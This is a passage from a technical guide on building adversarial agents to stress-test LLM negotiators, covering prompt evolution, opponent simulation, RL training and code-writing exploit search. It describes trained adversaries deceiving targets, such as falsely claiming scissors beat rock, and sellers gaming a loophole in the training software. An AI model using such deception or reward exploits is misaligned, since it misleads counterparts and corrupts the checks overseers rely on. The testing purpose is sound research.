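Some groups consisted of ordinary bargaining, such as proposing an even split or trading concessions. The grouping is based on wording, not earnings, so it doesn't show which tactics produced the gain. Part of the gain may come from tougher demands that would have worked without any message.

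Messages can affect the outcome on their own, though. Zhang and colleagues had agents bargain with their simulated negotiator twice, with and without its natural-language messages, while its rules for prices and acceptance stayed the same. Without the messages, Claude Opus 4.6 captured more of the bargaining range (the distance between the two sides' price limits) in the deals it closed, rising from 0.678 to 0.718, and Grok 4.20 rose from 0.596 to 0.635. Nobody had optimized these messages against either model. A tester can run a similar check on an optimized adversary by replaying its offers without the text.

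### Evolving an emotional policy

The space of possible instructions is enormous, but a tester can search a small part of it thoroughly. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varies only the emotion that a buyer expresses while haggling over a price. Before each turn, the buyer's model receives a line stating its current emotional state, which is one of seven: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or none. A 7 × 7 table gives the probability of each next state given the current one. Each row must sum to 1, so the table has 7 × 6 = 42 free numbers. Two more numbers control the randomness of the replies.

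The search keeps a population of such policies, and Long and colleagues tried sizes of 10, 20 and 50. Every policy negotiates with the seller and receives a reward R. A policy's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to exp(R/λ), so a larger λ gives weak policies a better chance. Pairs of parents exchange parts of their emotion sequences, random mutations replace single emotions, and the software recalculates the tables from the new sequences. The best policies pass unchanged into the next generation.

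The reward is zero without a deal. With one, it is proportional to

savings / (1 + log of the number of turns)

This reward can score smaller savings higher if they come sooner, so maximizing it is not the same as searching for a best response. With natural logarithms, savings of 40% in 6 turns score 0.40/2.79 ≈ 0.143, while savings of 45% in 10 turns score 0.45/3.30 ≈ 0.136. A tester who wants a lower bound on the target's losses should use the payoff alone.

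Long and colleagues report how far the price fell from the seller's opening figure:

| Iterations | Buyer's savings | Turns per negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 9.5 |
| 3 | 35.4% | 7.1 |
| 5 | 41.7% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 5.5 |

The first policies are random, so the low savings after one iteration suggest that merely switching between emotions achieves little. Savings fell slightly between iterations 5 and 10 while the negotiations got shorter, as one would expect from a reward that increases with speed.

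Long and colleagues tested all nine pairings of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 as buyer and seller, on 20 products priced from $50 to $5,000. In every pairing, the evolved buyer saved more than a buyer with a fixed emotion or no prescribed emotion. Among the fixed emotions, GPT-5-mini sellers conceded more to anger and disgust, and DeepSeek sellers conceded more to sadness and fear. Gemini sellers barely reacted to any fixed emotion but still conceded to the evolved policy.

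The narrow class makes such results easy to interpret but limits what the search can find. For example, the search can't select for a false claim about a rival offer, because no number in the table represents such a claim. Long and colleagues describe deceptive tactics, including invented demand for the product, and attribute them to the optimization. But their examples come from the sellers, whose instructions the search never changed.

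### Rewriting the instruction after reading transcripts

Tree search reduces each episode to a number and ignores what was said. Reflective prompt evolution methods such as GEPA instead have a language model read the transcripts, look for what went wrong and rewrite the instruction. When Xie and colleagues ran GEPA on GPT-4o-mini, the model's average win rate across five text games rose from 25.1% with its default prompt to 32.0%. The win rate rose from 39.1% to 52.2% in Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, but only from 31.3% to 36.8% in a simple negotiation game.

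Zhang and colleagues calculate what an ideal player would earn from their simulated negotiator, so a tester can see how much a better prompt could still gain, which a win rate doesn't show. The 13 language agents they tested, none of them optimized against the negotiator, earned between 22% and 77% of what the ideal player would.

A tester could evolve a prompt against such a simulator and measure how much of the remaining gap the search closes. The simulator's decisions depend only on prices, timing and its hidden traits, so messages have no effect on them, and the trial would show only how well the search finds better offers. Against a language agent, the search could also find more persuasive wording, but no one could calculate the best possible result.

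Xie and colleagues added a memory to this kind of search. They run 8 prompts through 5 generations and play 50 games per prompt in each generation, for a total of 2,000 games. After every generation, a model extracts lessons from finished games and stores them in a shared bank. The method merges similar lessons and, when two contradict each other, deletes both. Three quarters of the prompts in the next generation start with a sample of these lessons. In the same five games, GPT-4o-mini's average win rate rose to 49.5%, and they report that evolving prompts without the memory brought only modest gains. In the three games for which they give token counts, their method used about 91,000 output tokens on average, compared with 114,000 for GEPA.

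The prompts evolved against a copy of the same model with its default prompt and were then tested against three other models, so the win rates measure general strength. A tester building an adversary would use the target as the opponent during both evolution and testing. The lessons would then describe the target's habits, and the memory bank would also serve as a record of its weaknesses.

### Choosing each message by simulating the reply

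An adversary can also search during the episode, one message at a time. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in repeated negotiations. At each turn, the agent generates five different strategies and drafts a message and a move for each. Another model reads the earlier episodes, summarizes how the opponent tends to behave, and then plays the opponent's part. The agent and this stand-in play out the rest of the negotiation from each draft, and the agent sends the draft with the highest simulated payoff.

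Liu and colleagues tested the method with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 in two games, with two roles or starting positions in each. It improved on the plain model in all 12 cases and beat the other methods in 11, though sometimes by very little. One of those methods, which had the model simulate the whole procedure in its own reasoning without a separate stand-in, did worse in all but one case. The opponents remembered earlier episodes and could change their behavior, so the gains don't measure how exploitable a fixed target is. A fixed target should be easier to imitate, because evidence from earlier episodes doesn't go out of date.

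The method depends on how closely the stand-in matches the target. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and at each turn the stand-in's reply probabilities differ from the target's by at most ε in total variation, the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any set of replies. Liu and colleagues prove that the simulated value of a plan is then wrong by at most the sum of these errors over the target's remaining turns. With five turns left and ε = 0.05, a value can be off by up to 0.25. The values of two drafts can be wrong in opposite directions, so the higher-scoring draft is guaranteed to be better only if the simulated values differ by more than 0.5. The guarantee is weaker still for free text, because two models rarely produce the same sentence and ε is therefore close to 1 unless the tester reduces replies to a few categories such as accept, refuse and counteroffer.

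A tester who can restart the target mid-game doesn't need a stand-in, because the simulations can use the target itself. But this uses up the query budget quickly. In a ten-turn episode where the adversary moves first, simulating the rest of the game once takes up to five target replies on the adversary's first turn, four on its second, and so on down to one on its fifth, or 15 in total. With five drafts per turn, the simulations take up to 5 × 15 = 75 target replies, compared with five in the episode itself.

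Restarts can also leak private information. The restarted target still has the same hidden facts, such as the lowest price it will accept, so the search chooses the winning draft partly using information the adversary shouldn't have. To prevent this, the tester can draw new hidden facts for each simulation, consistent with what the adversary has seen so far.

With open weights, a tester can also use gradients to look for token sequences that make a chosen reply more likely, though such sequences often read as gibberish.

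### How the search fails, and how to tell from the logs

A language model asked for variants tends to produce text close to its default output. Liu and colleagues compared brainstormed drafts with drafts sampled independently from the same model and found that the independent drafts were more similar in meaning and in the prices they proposed. With Qwen3 as the buyer, brainstormed drafts improved on plain play by 10.0, compared with 1.6 for independent drafts.

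The same problem could explain why posing as the host appeared in all four of Wang and colleagues' games. The tactic may exploit a weakness that the targets share, or it may be a habit of GPT-5.2, which wrote every message. In the logs, a search stuck in this way produces variants with very similar text and nearly identical opening demands, and the 12 average scores in a round differ by no more than sampling error would explain. The tester can ask for a list of distinct strategies before any instruction is written, as Liu and colleagues do, or assign playing styles from a fixed catalog, as Xie and colleagues do for some of their new prompts.

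Greedy selection can also discard ideas that work only after several revisions. In the split of 100, a demand of 95 is worth 65 if the target accepts and nothing if it refuses, while an even split that the target always accepts is worth 20. The demand of 95 must be accepted more than 20/65 of the time, or about 31%, to rank above the even split. A message that gets it accepted a quarter of the time averages 16.25, so the search may drop it even if one more revision would have raised the rate to 90%.

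The tester can spot this by checking the dropped variants for any with a low average payoff but a few very high ones. Another sign is that every survivor descends from the same instruction after a round or two. Reserving one of the four places for the variant with the best single episodes would keep such variants in the search a little longer. Selecting variants in proportion to exp(R/λ), as *EvoEmo* does, has a similar effect.

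Noise in the scores helps the wrong variants. When a search ranks dozens of averages from a few episodes each, the top one is likely to owe part of its score to luck. Xie and colleagues point out that a prompt with three wins from three games may be no better than the others. They rank prompts by estimated skill minus a multiple of its uncertainty:

S = μ − κσ, with κ = 1

If variants are ranked by their average surplus minus its uncertainty, one that averages 45 with an uncertainty of 12 scores 33 and ranks below one that averages 38 with an uncertainty of 3, which scores 35. When variants that ranked high by luck play again, their scores drop and the order of the top variants changes. In a log without replays, a high score for a parent whose variants all do much worse suggests that the parent was lucky.

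Luck also affects the whole search. Xie and colleagues ran each prompt optimizer three times on GPT-4o-mini. The standard deviation of the three results was 11.3% of the mean for GEPA and 6.4% for their own method. A tester who runs only one search can't see this variation. If several searches against the same target return adversaries with very different scores on fresh episodes, the weaker searches clearly missed stronger adversaries, and the best one may have too.

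Finally, a fixed instruction may not suit how an episode develops. The adversary's model reads the target's replies, but an instruction that commits it to one story can keep it telling that story after it has failed. Models don't reliably correct such problems from experience. Liu and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate for 20 episodes under each of 49 pairings of seven prompts, with the full history available. In most pairings, the average reward in the last five episodes was about the same as in the first five. No prompt was best against all the others.

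An adversary with this problem repeats a demand after a refusal, or sends nearly the same messages in every episode whatever the target says. Its payoffs also fall into two clusters, depending on whether the script worked. The results against GPT-5.2 in the split of 100 fit that pattern. An even split in the seven episodes that ended without a deal would have earned the adversary another 20 in each and raised its average from 39.1 to 46.1. GPT-5.2 accepted roughly even splits from the seed adversary, but it might have refused one from an opponent that had just tried to trick it. A tester could find out by restarting those seven episodes shortly before they ended and having the adversary offer 50.

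## Training an adversary with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the adversary's model. The adversary plays many episodes against the target, and training makes the messages and moves from its better episodes more likely. A prompt search changes only the model's instructions, which may not help if the model keeps repeating a demand after a refusal or would never generate a certain lie.

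### The training loop

The target runs inside the game environment, next to the software that applies the rules. Each training step has four parts:

1. The environment starts a batch of episodes and hands out the private information.
2. The adversary writes messages and moves with its current weights. After each one, the environment shows the target its view of the game and passes the reply back.
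3. The software calculates the adversary's payoff, which serves as the reward.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the adversary's weights, and the next step starts with the new ones.

The target's weights stay fixed, and the adversary isn't trained to imitate the target's words. For example, *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) trains a seller on each dialogue as one sequence, with the buyer's tokens masked out of the training calculation.

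Let θ be the adversary's weights, and let π(a | h) be the probability that it writes a after the history h. The log-probability of a whole episode is a sum of three parts:

log P(episode) = sum of log π(a | h) over the adversary's turns + sum of log τ over the target's replies + sum of the log-probabilities of the chance events

Only the first part depends on θ, so the other two vanish when the algorithm takes the gradient. That leaves the policy-gradient update:

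change in θ ∝ average over episodes of [ sum over turns t of A_t × gradient of log π(a_t | h_t) ]

A_t is the advantage of turn t, which is the payoff from that turn onward minus a baseline. The update makes the adversary's message at turn t more likely if A_t is positive and less likely if it is negative. The update uses the target's replies and the payoffs but not the target's probabilities or weights, so it also works against a commercial model behind an API.

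### Trust-and-Split and the group baseline

Piche and colleagues' experiment in the game Trust-and-Split is the clearest case of this method used against a fixed language agent. An episode has ten rounds, with ten coins to split in each. In every round, the two players hold different hands from rock, paper and scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other, so neither player knows what the coins are worth to it until it learns the other's hand. Each player sends one message, then both simultaneously state how many coins they want. If the claims total more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their claims.

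If both players are honest and the winning hand takes everything, one earns 100 and the other nothing, for an average of 50 each over many rounds. If both always claim all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 or 5, for an average of 27.5. A player who always claims ten coins gets at least five whatever the opponent does, so the target can secure an average of 27.5 per round without trusting the opponent. This makes 27.5 a natural reference value. An adversary can average at most 55, by taking every coin in every round.

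A lucky hand changes the payoff tenfold, which makes it hard to see which messages worked. Piche and colleagues therefore play K games with the same random seed, so that all K games have the same hands, and compare them only with each other:

A for game k = G for game k − average of G over the other K − 1 games

G is the payoff from the current round onward, with each later round counting 0.96 times as much as the one before. The example below has two groups of four games and, for simplicity, covers a single round.

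| Adversary's hand | Payoffs in the four games | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Losing | 10, 5, 5, 0 | +6.7, 0, 0, −6.7 |
| Winning | 100, 100, 100, 50 | +16.7, +16.7, +16.7, −50 |

In the first group of four games, the adversary won all ten coins in one game by lying, earned 5 in each of the two games where both players claimed everything, and earned 0 in the last, where it honestly claimed nothing. The payoffs from the other three games average (5 + 5 + 0)/3 = 3.3, so the lie gets an advantage of 10 − 3.3 = 6.7 and becomes more likely. In one game from the second group, the adversary earned 50 when it could have earned 100, and the messages from that game become less likely.

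Without the grouping, the algorithm would compare each game with all seven others. The successful lie would then have an advantage of −41.4, and the wasted good hand +4.3. Such errors average out over many batches, but training then needs more games. When Piche and colleagues removed the grouping from another training method in the same game, the average reward fell from 41.3 to 27.0.

The shared seed doesn't remove all luck, because the target samples its replies and can answer the same message differently in two games. Some versions of the method, usually called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), also divide each advantage by the spread of payoffs within its group. This would give both groups in the example a similar influence on the weights, but training would no longer follow the average payoff exactly. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann,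 Ghili and colleagues, 2026) divides advantages this way, with groups of eight.

### Exploiting GPT-OSS-120B

The adversary was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and the target was GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort. Piche and colleagues trained the adversary with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which keep the original weight matrices fixed and add the product of two thin matrices to each one. With a rank of 32, a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix needs 256,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million. They used a batch size of 64 and a small penalty for drifting from the original model. Each of the three runs took about 56 hours on a single H100 graphics processor.

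The adversary earned little at first. After roughly 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and its reward rose while the target's fell. In some transcripts, the adversary misstated which hand wins. Holding scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and the target should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. Piche and colleagues observe that the target spent its reasoning on arithmetic and not on whether its opponent might be deceiving it. Higher reasoning effort might leave more room for that check, but they tested only the low setting.

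Under the game's rules, this lie harms the target far more than it benefits the adversary. If the target believes it and gives up every coin, the adversary earns 10, which is 5 more than it would get if both claimed everything. The target earns nothing, but would have earned 100 if both sides had played honestly. A tester who reports only the adversary's gain would miss most of the damage. The lie also misstates the rules, so it counts only toward the score that allows impersonation.

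Piche and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, also at low reasoning effort. Exploitation began after roughly 150 steps, and the transcripts contain the same lie about the hands. They ran only one seed because of rate limits and cost (about $300 in API fees for the run), so we can't tell from this result how often training would succeed.

### When the adversary learned to cooperate

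The same method gave a very different result against a target that Piche and colleagues had trained themselves. They started from Qwen2.5-7B and used Advantage Alignment, a method that rewards reciprocity by changing the credit for each round:

credit for round t = A_t + βγ × B_t × (discounted sum of A over earlier rounds)

A is the agent's own advantage, B is its opponent's, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ is the discount factor. If the agent has done well recently, the sum is positive and the extra term rewards moves that help the opponent. If the agent has done badly, the sum is negative and the term rewards moves that hurt the opponent. The resulting agent mostly cooperates with cooperative players and takes the coins for itself after an opponent has been greedy.

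Piche and colleagues froze this agent and trained a new adversary against it in eight runs. The adversary never outscored the target and learned to cooperate. They conclude that cooperation is the best response, but the training curves could look the same if training had missed a better strategy.

Their other matches support the first interpretation. The table shows average rewards per round when the Advantage Alignment agent played against three kinds of trained opponent.

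| Opponent | Opponent earns | Advantage Alignment agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own reward, and greedy | 30.0 | 26.2 |
| Trained for the sum of both rewards | 37.1 | 44.9 |
| Another Advantage Alignment agent | 41.6 | 41.6 |

Greed earned the adversary the least because it can lose more from being punished than it gains by cheating. Suppose the target cooperates unless the adversary was greedy in the previous round, in which case the target claims all ten coins for one round. An adversary with a losing hand can gain at most 10 by cheating. In the next round, the punishment lowers its payoff by 50 if it has the winning hand and raises it from 0 to 5 if it has the losing one. The average loss is 22.5, more than twice the gain.

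Full cooperation is still not quite the best response to such a target, because the target cannot punish greed in the tenth and last round. An adversary that counted the rounds could claim every coin whenever it held a losing hand in that round, and would earn at least 5 more in half of the episodes. Full cooperation earns about 500 per episode, so a reward curve would hardly show whether the adversary had learned to do this.

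A larger gap could come from language. A target that punishes greed may still act on a false claim about which hand wins, but training can reinforce such a claim only after the adversary produces one. A tester could start from the adversary that already makes this kind of claim to GPT-OSS-120B. If it stopped doing so during training against the new target, that would be better evidence that the target resists the claim than a run in which the claim never appeared.

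The average over eight runs may also combine results against two kinds of target, since two of the eight Advantage Alignment agents became greedy during their own training. Claiming everything is the sensible response to those two. Piche and colleagues note that a worst-case guarantee is hard to define when the game isn't zero-sum.

### What trained bargainers learn, and when

Several 2026 studies train language models to negotiate against frozen opponents. They aim to produce a strong negotiator rather than to test the opponent, but the training loop is the same as for an adversary, and they report more detailed training curves. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy products from a frozen copy of the same model. The buyer's reward was the fraction it captured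 of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. It received zero if the negotiation ended without a deal, and a penalty of 1 if it exceeded its budget or broke the format.

For the first 12 iterations, the buyer's opening offers fell and its reward rose. Between iterations 12 and 20, it demanded so much that the seller kept walking away. The deal rate fell to its lowest point, conversations grew longer and the average reward stalled. The buyer then raised its opening offers slightly, and the deal rate recovered. After iteration 30, it lowered its offers again and still closed about 90% of the deals that could benefit both sides, though conversations were longer than before. On products it had not seen in training, its average reward rose from 0.01 to 0.77.

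The same team also trained a seller, which learned in a different order. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the seller negotiated with three buyers at once and had too few messages to bargain fully with each. The buyers were frozen copies of a model already trained to bargain. The seller learned not to sell below cost during the first 12 steps. From then until about step 30, it learned to close more deals, though at prices barely above cost. After that, it learned to ask for high prices and to find the buyer with the largest budget. Its average reward rose from about 0.07 at step 30 to 0.55 at step 72.

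A tester who had stopped the seller's run at step 30, or the buyer's during its deadlock, would have badly underestimated how much the opponent could lose. A reward curve that stays flat for ten steps is therefore poor evidence that training has finished. The share of deals and the price per deal are more informative, because they can move in opposite directions while the average reward stays flat.

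The learned tactics are fairly ordinary. In one transcript, the trained buyer has a budget of $56 for a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. It opens at $10, moves to $25 and then $30, presents that as its final offer and gets the deal. The sellers that Tabacof and Joglekar trained learned to put a full proposal on the table at once. Their 12-billion-parameter model named contract terms in its first message in 2.4% of negotiations before training and in 76.6% after its best run. In both this model and a larger one, about nine tenths of the seller's gain came from the buyer's losses when training used a lower learning rate. At a higher rate, the share was about half, and the seller also found deals with more total value.

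### Beating one opponent and being strong in general

Training an adversary calls for different choices than training a negotiator, which is meant to do well against opponents it has never met. The adversary is meant to get the highest payoff against one target, and its failure against others doesn't matter.

Liu and colleagues' software intercepts any reply in which the seller agrees to a price below its cost, so that the buyer can't learn to rely on such mistakes. But training an adversary should expose this kind of weakness, so the environment shouldn't include such a safeguard if the deployed target doesn't have one.

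The buyer's skills did transfer. Against GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, a seller it had not faced in training, it captured 41% of the available surplus, compared with 18% for GPT-5.4 playing the buyer. The published results give 0.408 as both the average reward and the share of surplus in closed deals, which can't both be right because a quarter of the feasible negotiations ended without a deal. If 0.408 is the share in closed deals, the average reward was at most about 0.31, and the same correction lowers GPT-5.4's to about 0.17. On those figures, each buyer earned roughly 40% of what it had earned from the training seller, so most of the drop may reflect a tougher opponent. The trained buyer also reached a deal less often, in 75% of feasible negotiations instead of 92%, while GPT-5.4's rate stayed at about 91%. This suggests the trained buyer had learned how far it could push one particular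 seller.

Changing a seller model's prompt can make it a much harder opponent. When Liu and colleagues told the seller model used in training to be stubborn, the buyer's share of the surplus in closed deals fell from 84% to 13%. An adversary trained against one version of a target may therefore give a very loose lower bound on how exploitable another version is.

Tabacof and Joglekar found that a trained adversary's gains did not always transfer to new models. They trained Gemma 4 sellers against a mixture of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then tested them against GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. One 2.3-billion-parameter seller, trained at ten times the usual learning rate, improved by 0.112 against Terra, on a scale where the best possible contract scores 1. Against Sonnet 5, its score changed by −0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero. The seller had learned to refuse concessions, which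 worked on OpenAI's models but not on Anthropic's. Because the test included only one model from each company, the difference could also be due to the individual models.

Tabacof and Joglekar treat this result as overfitting, which it is for a general negotiator, but a seller that specializes in its training opponents is closer to what a tester needs. In validation during training, this seller scored 0.62 at step 56, compared with 0.41 for a more moderate run at the same size, while the two were nearly equal against the new buyers. Part of that advantage may have come from a loophole in the training software. The tester should therefore choose between candidate adversaries by playing them against the target under the final rules. Later matches against other models can show whether those models share the weakness.

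### Model size and learning rate

Tabacof and Joglekar also provide the best comparison of sizes. The table shows each seller's average score over 1,152 negotiations with the two unfamiliar buyers. A deal scores between 0 and 1, and a negotiation without a deal scores −0.3.

| Seller's effective parameters | Before training | Learning rate 10⁻⁶, 104 steps | Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶, 56 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
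| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

At the lower rate, the gain from training grows with model size, from almost nothing to 0.078. Tripling the rate helped the two smaller models most, even with about half as many steps. The trained 2.3-billion-parameter model still scored below the untrained 12-billion-parameter one. The table doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Tabacof and Joglekar trained each model once per setting, the two smaller models have a different architecture, and the larger ones used more computation.

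A tester who ran only the lower learning rate, shown in the first row, could have concluded that the buyers would concede nothing more, when training had barely changed the seller. The tester can detect this from the logged KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. It was about 0.009 at the end of the slow run and 0.047 in the faster one. If the reward is flat and the KL divergence is near zero, the adversary has hardly trained, and the tester should raise the learning rate before drawing any conclusion about the target.

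An adversary can be smaller than its target. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to exploit a model with about 120 billion. Liu and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter buyer earned nearly twice as much from the same seller as GPT-5.4 did.

### Sparse rewards and the warm start

If every game in a group gives the same reward, every advantage is zero and the adversary learns nothing from the group. Suppose that, in the split of 100, the adversary gets a lopsided demand accepted by lying in 2% of episodes and is refused in the rest. A group of eight then contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, so the other 85% of groups provide no training signal. The training curves show the reward staying at the refusal payoff, with a spread within groups close to zero. The transcripts show episode after episode ending in the same refusal.

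Trust-and-Split avoids the problem because every round gives some reward, even when the players disagree. In other games, the tester can start with an adversary that already succeeds sometimes, for instance by giving it the best instruction from a prompt search. Another option is to first use supervised training on example games. Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself, then trained them with reinforcement learning against a frozen GPT-4.1.

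The second stage mostly reversed the effect of the first. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter model playing the buyer against GPT-4.1. Multiplying the two measured columns gives the share of the surplus the buyer earned per negotiation, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Stage | Deals closed | Share of surplus per deal | Share per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
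| After imitation | 69.8% | 40.8% | 28.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.8% | 20.4% | 14.2% |

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which gave a sensible refusal and a losing deal the same utility score of zero and so favored closing deals. Up to 1.5 of the reward's 2.5 possible points also came from well-formed replies and consistent offers rather than utility. The utility score alone should have favored the policy from before reinforcement learning, which earned twice as much, so something else in the reward or the training must have moved the model away from it. An adversary's reward should therefore be its payoff, with at most a small penalty for malformed replies. The tester should also keep the warm-started model as a candidate, because it may be the strongest.

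Long negotiations can also exceed the token limit used in training. In Bergemann and colleagues' setup, each round adds about 1,100 tokens, so a ten-round negotiation can approach the limit of 16,000. The researchers end any episode that exceeds the limit with a reward of zero and arrange for it to have almost no effect on the weights, rather than dropping it, which would bias training toward short negotiations.

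### Narrowing to one tactic

Testers should expect an adversary's replies to become somewhat less varied during training. Against a fixed target, at least one best response always makes the same choice in the same situation, so a well-trained adversary gains little by varying its choices. But the adversary may settle on the first tactic that works a little and stop trying others. In that case, the randomness of its replies falls early in training, and its reward levels off well below the maximum the rules allow.

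Repeated phrases are the easiest sign to find in transcripts. The Gemma seller trained at ten times the usual rate began 53.4% of its turns with "I appreciate," and in failed negotiations it gave versions of the same refusal to concede on all twelve of its turns. But an adversary that repeats an opening can still perform well. The 31-billion-parameter seller trained at the tripled rate began 30.3% of its turns with the same words and had the highest average score of all the sellers.

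The KL divergence didn't distinguish these two cases, since it was higher for the successful seller (0.437) than for the one that failed (0.313). Reading a sample of transcripts from every run is more reliable than setting a limit on the divergence. If runs with different seeds settle on different tactics, they expose several weaknesses, whereas a single run usually exposes only one or two.

### Unstable runs

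Reinforcement learning can also damage the model it trains. In the failed Advantage Alignment runs, Piche and colleagues found that the probabilities used to generate text increasingly differed from those the training software calculated for the same text. The updates became unreliable, the model's language drifted, and it stopped following the format. More replies then had to be retried, which slowed the games and left time for fewer training steps. When they used the same settings on Olmo 3, another open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps. The replies became much more random and were malformed.

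These runs used the same code that trained the adversaries, though they were not adversary runs. Rising randomness, more retries and slower steps are early signs of the problem, and garbled replies confirm it. Milder declines are also common. The validation score of Tabacof and Joglekar's 12-billion-parameter seller, trained at the tripled rate, peaked at 0.481 after 32 steps and had fallen to 0.368 by step 64. The tester should save the weights every few steps and choose among the saved versions, since the last may be much worse than the best.

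### Exploiting the software

An adversary's reward depends on the software that reads the moves, so training will also find mistakes in that software. In Tabacof and Joglekar's training environment, a seller could attach new terms to its acceptance, and the deal closed on those terms even though the buyer had never offered them. The final evaluation ignored such additions. Sellers attached terms to up to 5% of their closing acceptances at the lower learning rate, about the same as before training, and to 56% in the run at ten times that rate.

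A training reward well above the adversary's score in a separate, stricter implementation of the rules is a sign that it is exploiting the game software. Another sign is that its winning moves in the transcripts don't depend on anything the target agreed to. One adversary, playing the seller, leaked fragments of its structured moves into 91.6% of its messages, where the buyer could read them. A tester should check whether such fragments affect the target's replies. If they cause the target to write something the software can't parse, the adversary may be winning because of the rule for malformed replies rather than by bargaining better.

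An early version of Tabacof and Joglekar's evaluation software silently removed the seller's prose before the buyer saw it. Correcting this and other errors moved average scores by up to 0.4, several times the largest gain from training in the study. Reading a few complete exchanges as the target received them would catch this kind of mistake before a long run.

### The cost of target replies

Reinforcement learning needs many more replies from the target than a prompt search does. In Trust-and-Split, the target sends a message and a proposal in each of ten rounds, so one game takes 20 replies. If Piche and colleagues' batch of 64 means 64 games, their training used about 64,000 replies in the 50 steps before GPT-OSS-120B began to lose, and 192,000 in the 150 steps against GPT-5 nano. Liu and colleagues' buyer played 512 negotiations per iteration with up to six seller replies in each, or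 at most about 184,000 replies over 60 iterations.

Training against a local model mainly takes computing time. With a commercial target, fees and rate limits can end a run before the adversary has stopped improving. The reward curve is then still rising at the last step, as it was in the run against GPT-5 nano, where the gap between the two players was still growing. In such cases, the final score is still a lower bound on how well an adversary can do against the target, but probably a loose one.

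The cheapest remedy is to train against an open-weight model until the adversary plays properly, then switch to the real target for the remaining steps. Liu and colleagues' seller spent the first 30 of its 72 training steps learning the format, the price limits and how to close a deal, and it could probably have learned most of that against any competent buyer. Some tactics learned this way may also work on the real target, since the same lie about rock and scissors worked against both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano.

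## Having a language model write exploit strategies

A language model can also build an adversary. It reads transcripts of earlier episodes or other evidence about the target, describes a weakness, and writes a strategy to exploit it. The tester plays the strategy against the target and shows the model the results, and the model revises its diagnosis, its strategy or both. The strategy is usually code, but it can also be a written plan for another model to follow. When the strategy is code, the adversary class contains every program that the model will write.

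A prompt search keeps the instruction with the highest payoff, without requiring an explanation of why it works. A stated weakness, such as "the target lowers its demand after every refusal", is a claim about the target that the tester can check separately from the adversary's payoff and pass on to whoever has to fix the target.

Some methods fall between the two. Reflective prompt evolution analyzes transcripts but returns an instruction. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024), a language model proposes responses, and software scores each one against the opponent's current strategy and keeps the best. A quicker version stops at the first response that improves on the current score. The responses are instructions for a model that plays a dialogue game, so the method is closer to prompt search. *Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) has a language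 model propose moves in simple games and uses simulated play to choose among them. The model didn't have to find a weakness, because its prompt included what the opponent would probably play.

### Writing a best response as a program

The most detailed work on model-written strategies is Code-Space Response Oracles, a method that Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026. It adapts Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), an older procedure for approximating an equilibrium. PSRO keeps a growing collection of strategies. It repeatedly computes an equilibrium among the strategies collected so far, finds a best response to that mixture, and adds the response to the collection. Reinforcement learning usually supplies the best response. In the newer method, a language model writes it in Python:

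1. Play the collected programs against each other and compute their equilibrium mixture.
2. Write a prompt with the rules of the game, the programming interface, and the source code of the programs in the mixture. A summary by a language model can replace the code.
3. Have the model write a program that is a best response to the mixture.
4. Play the new program against the mixture and record its average payoff.
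5. Revise the program if the variant calls for it, then add it to the collection and return to step 1.

Step 5 has three variants. The simplest adds the first program without revision. In linear refinement, the software sends a program that loses on average back to the model with its score. It keeps a rewrite only if it scores higher, and stops after ten attempts or as soon as the program breaks even. The third variant uses AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves several separate groups of programs in parallel. A language model repeatedly modifies earlier programs, favoring those that scored well.

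A tester with one fixed target doesn't need the outer loop, because the mixture is just that target. But linear refinement would need a different stopping rule. In the split of 100, a program that refuses every deal breaks even, so the refinement would stop there without finding an exploit. Scoring also takes more computation, because 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors against a language agent require 1,000 target replies, while two programs can play the same match almost instantly.

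An earlier method, LLM-PSRO, replaced reinforcement learning with code generation. *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to checkers. In each round, a language model received the full source code of the current mixture and wrote several candidate programs. Each candidate played 1,000 games against the mixture, and the one with the best record joined the collection. This is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N programs independently and gets no feedback from their results.

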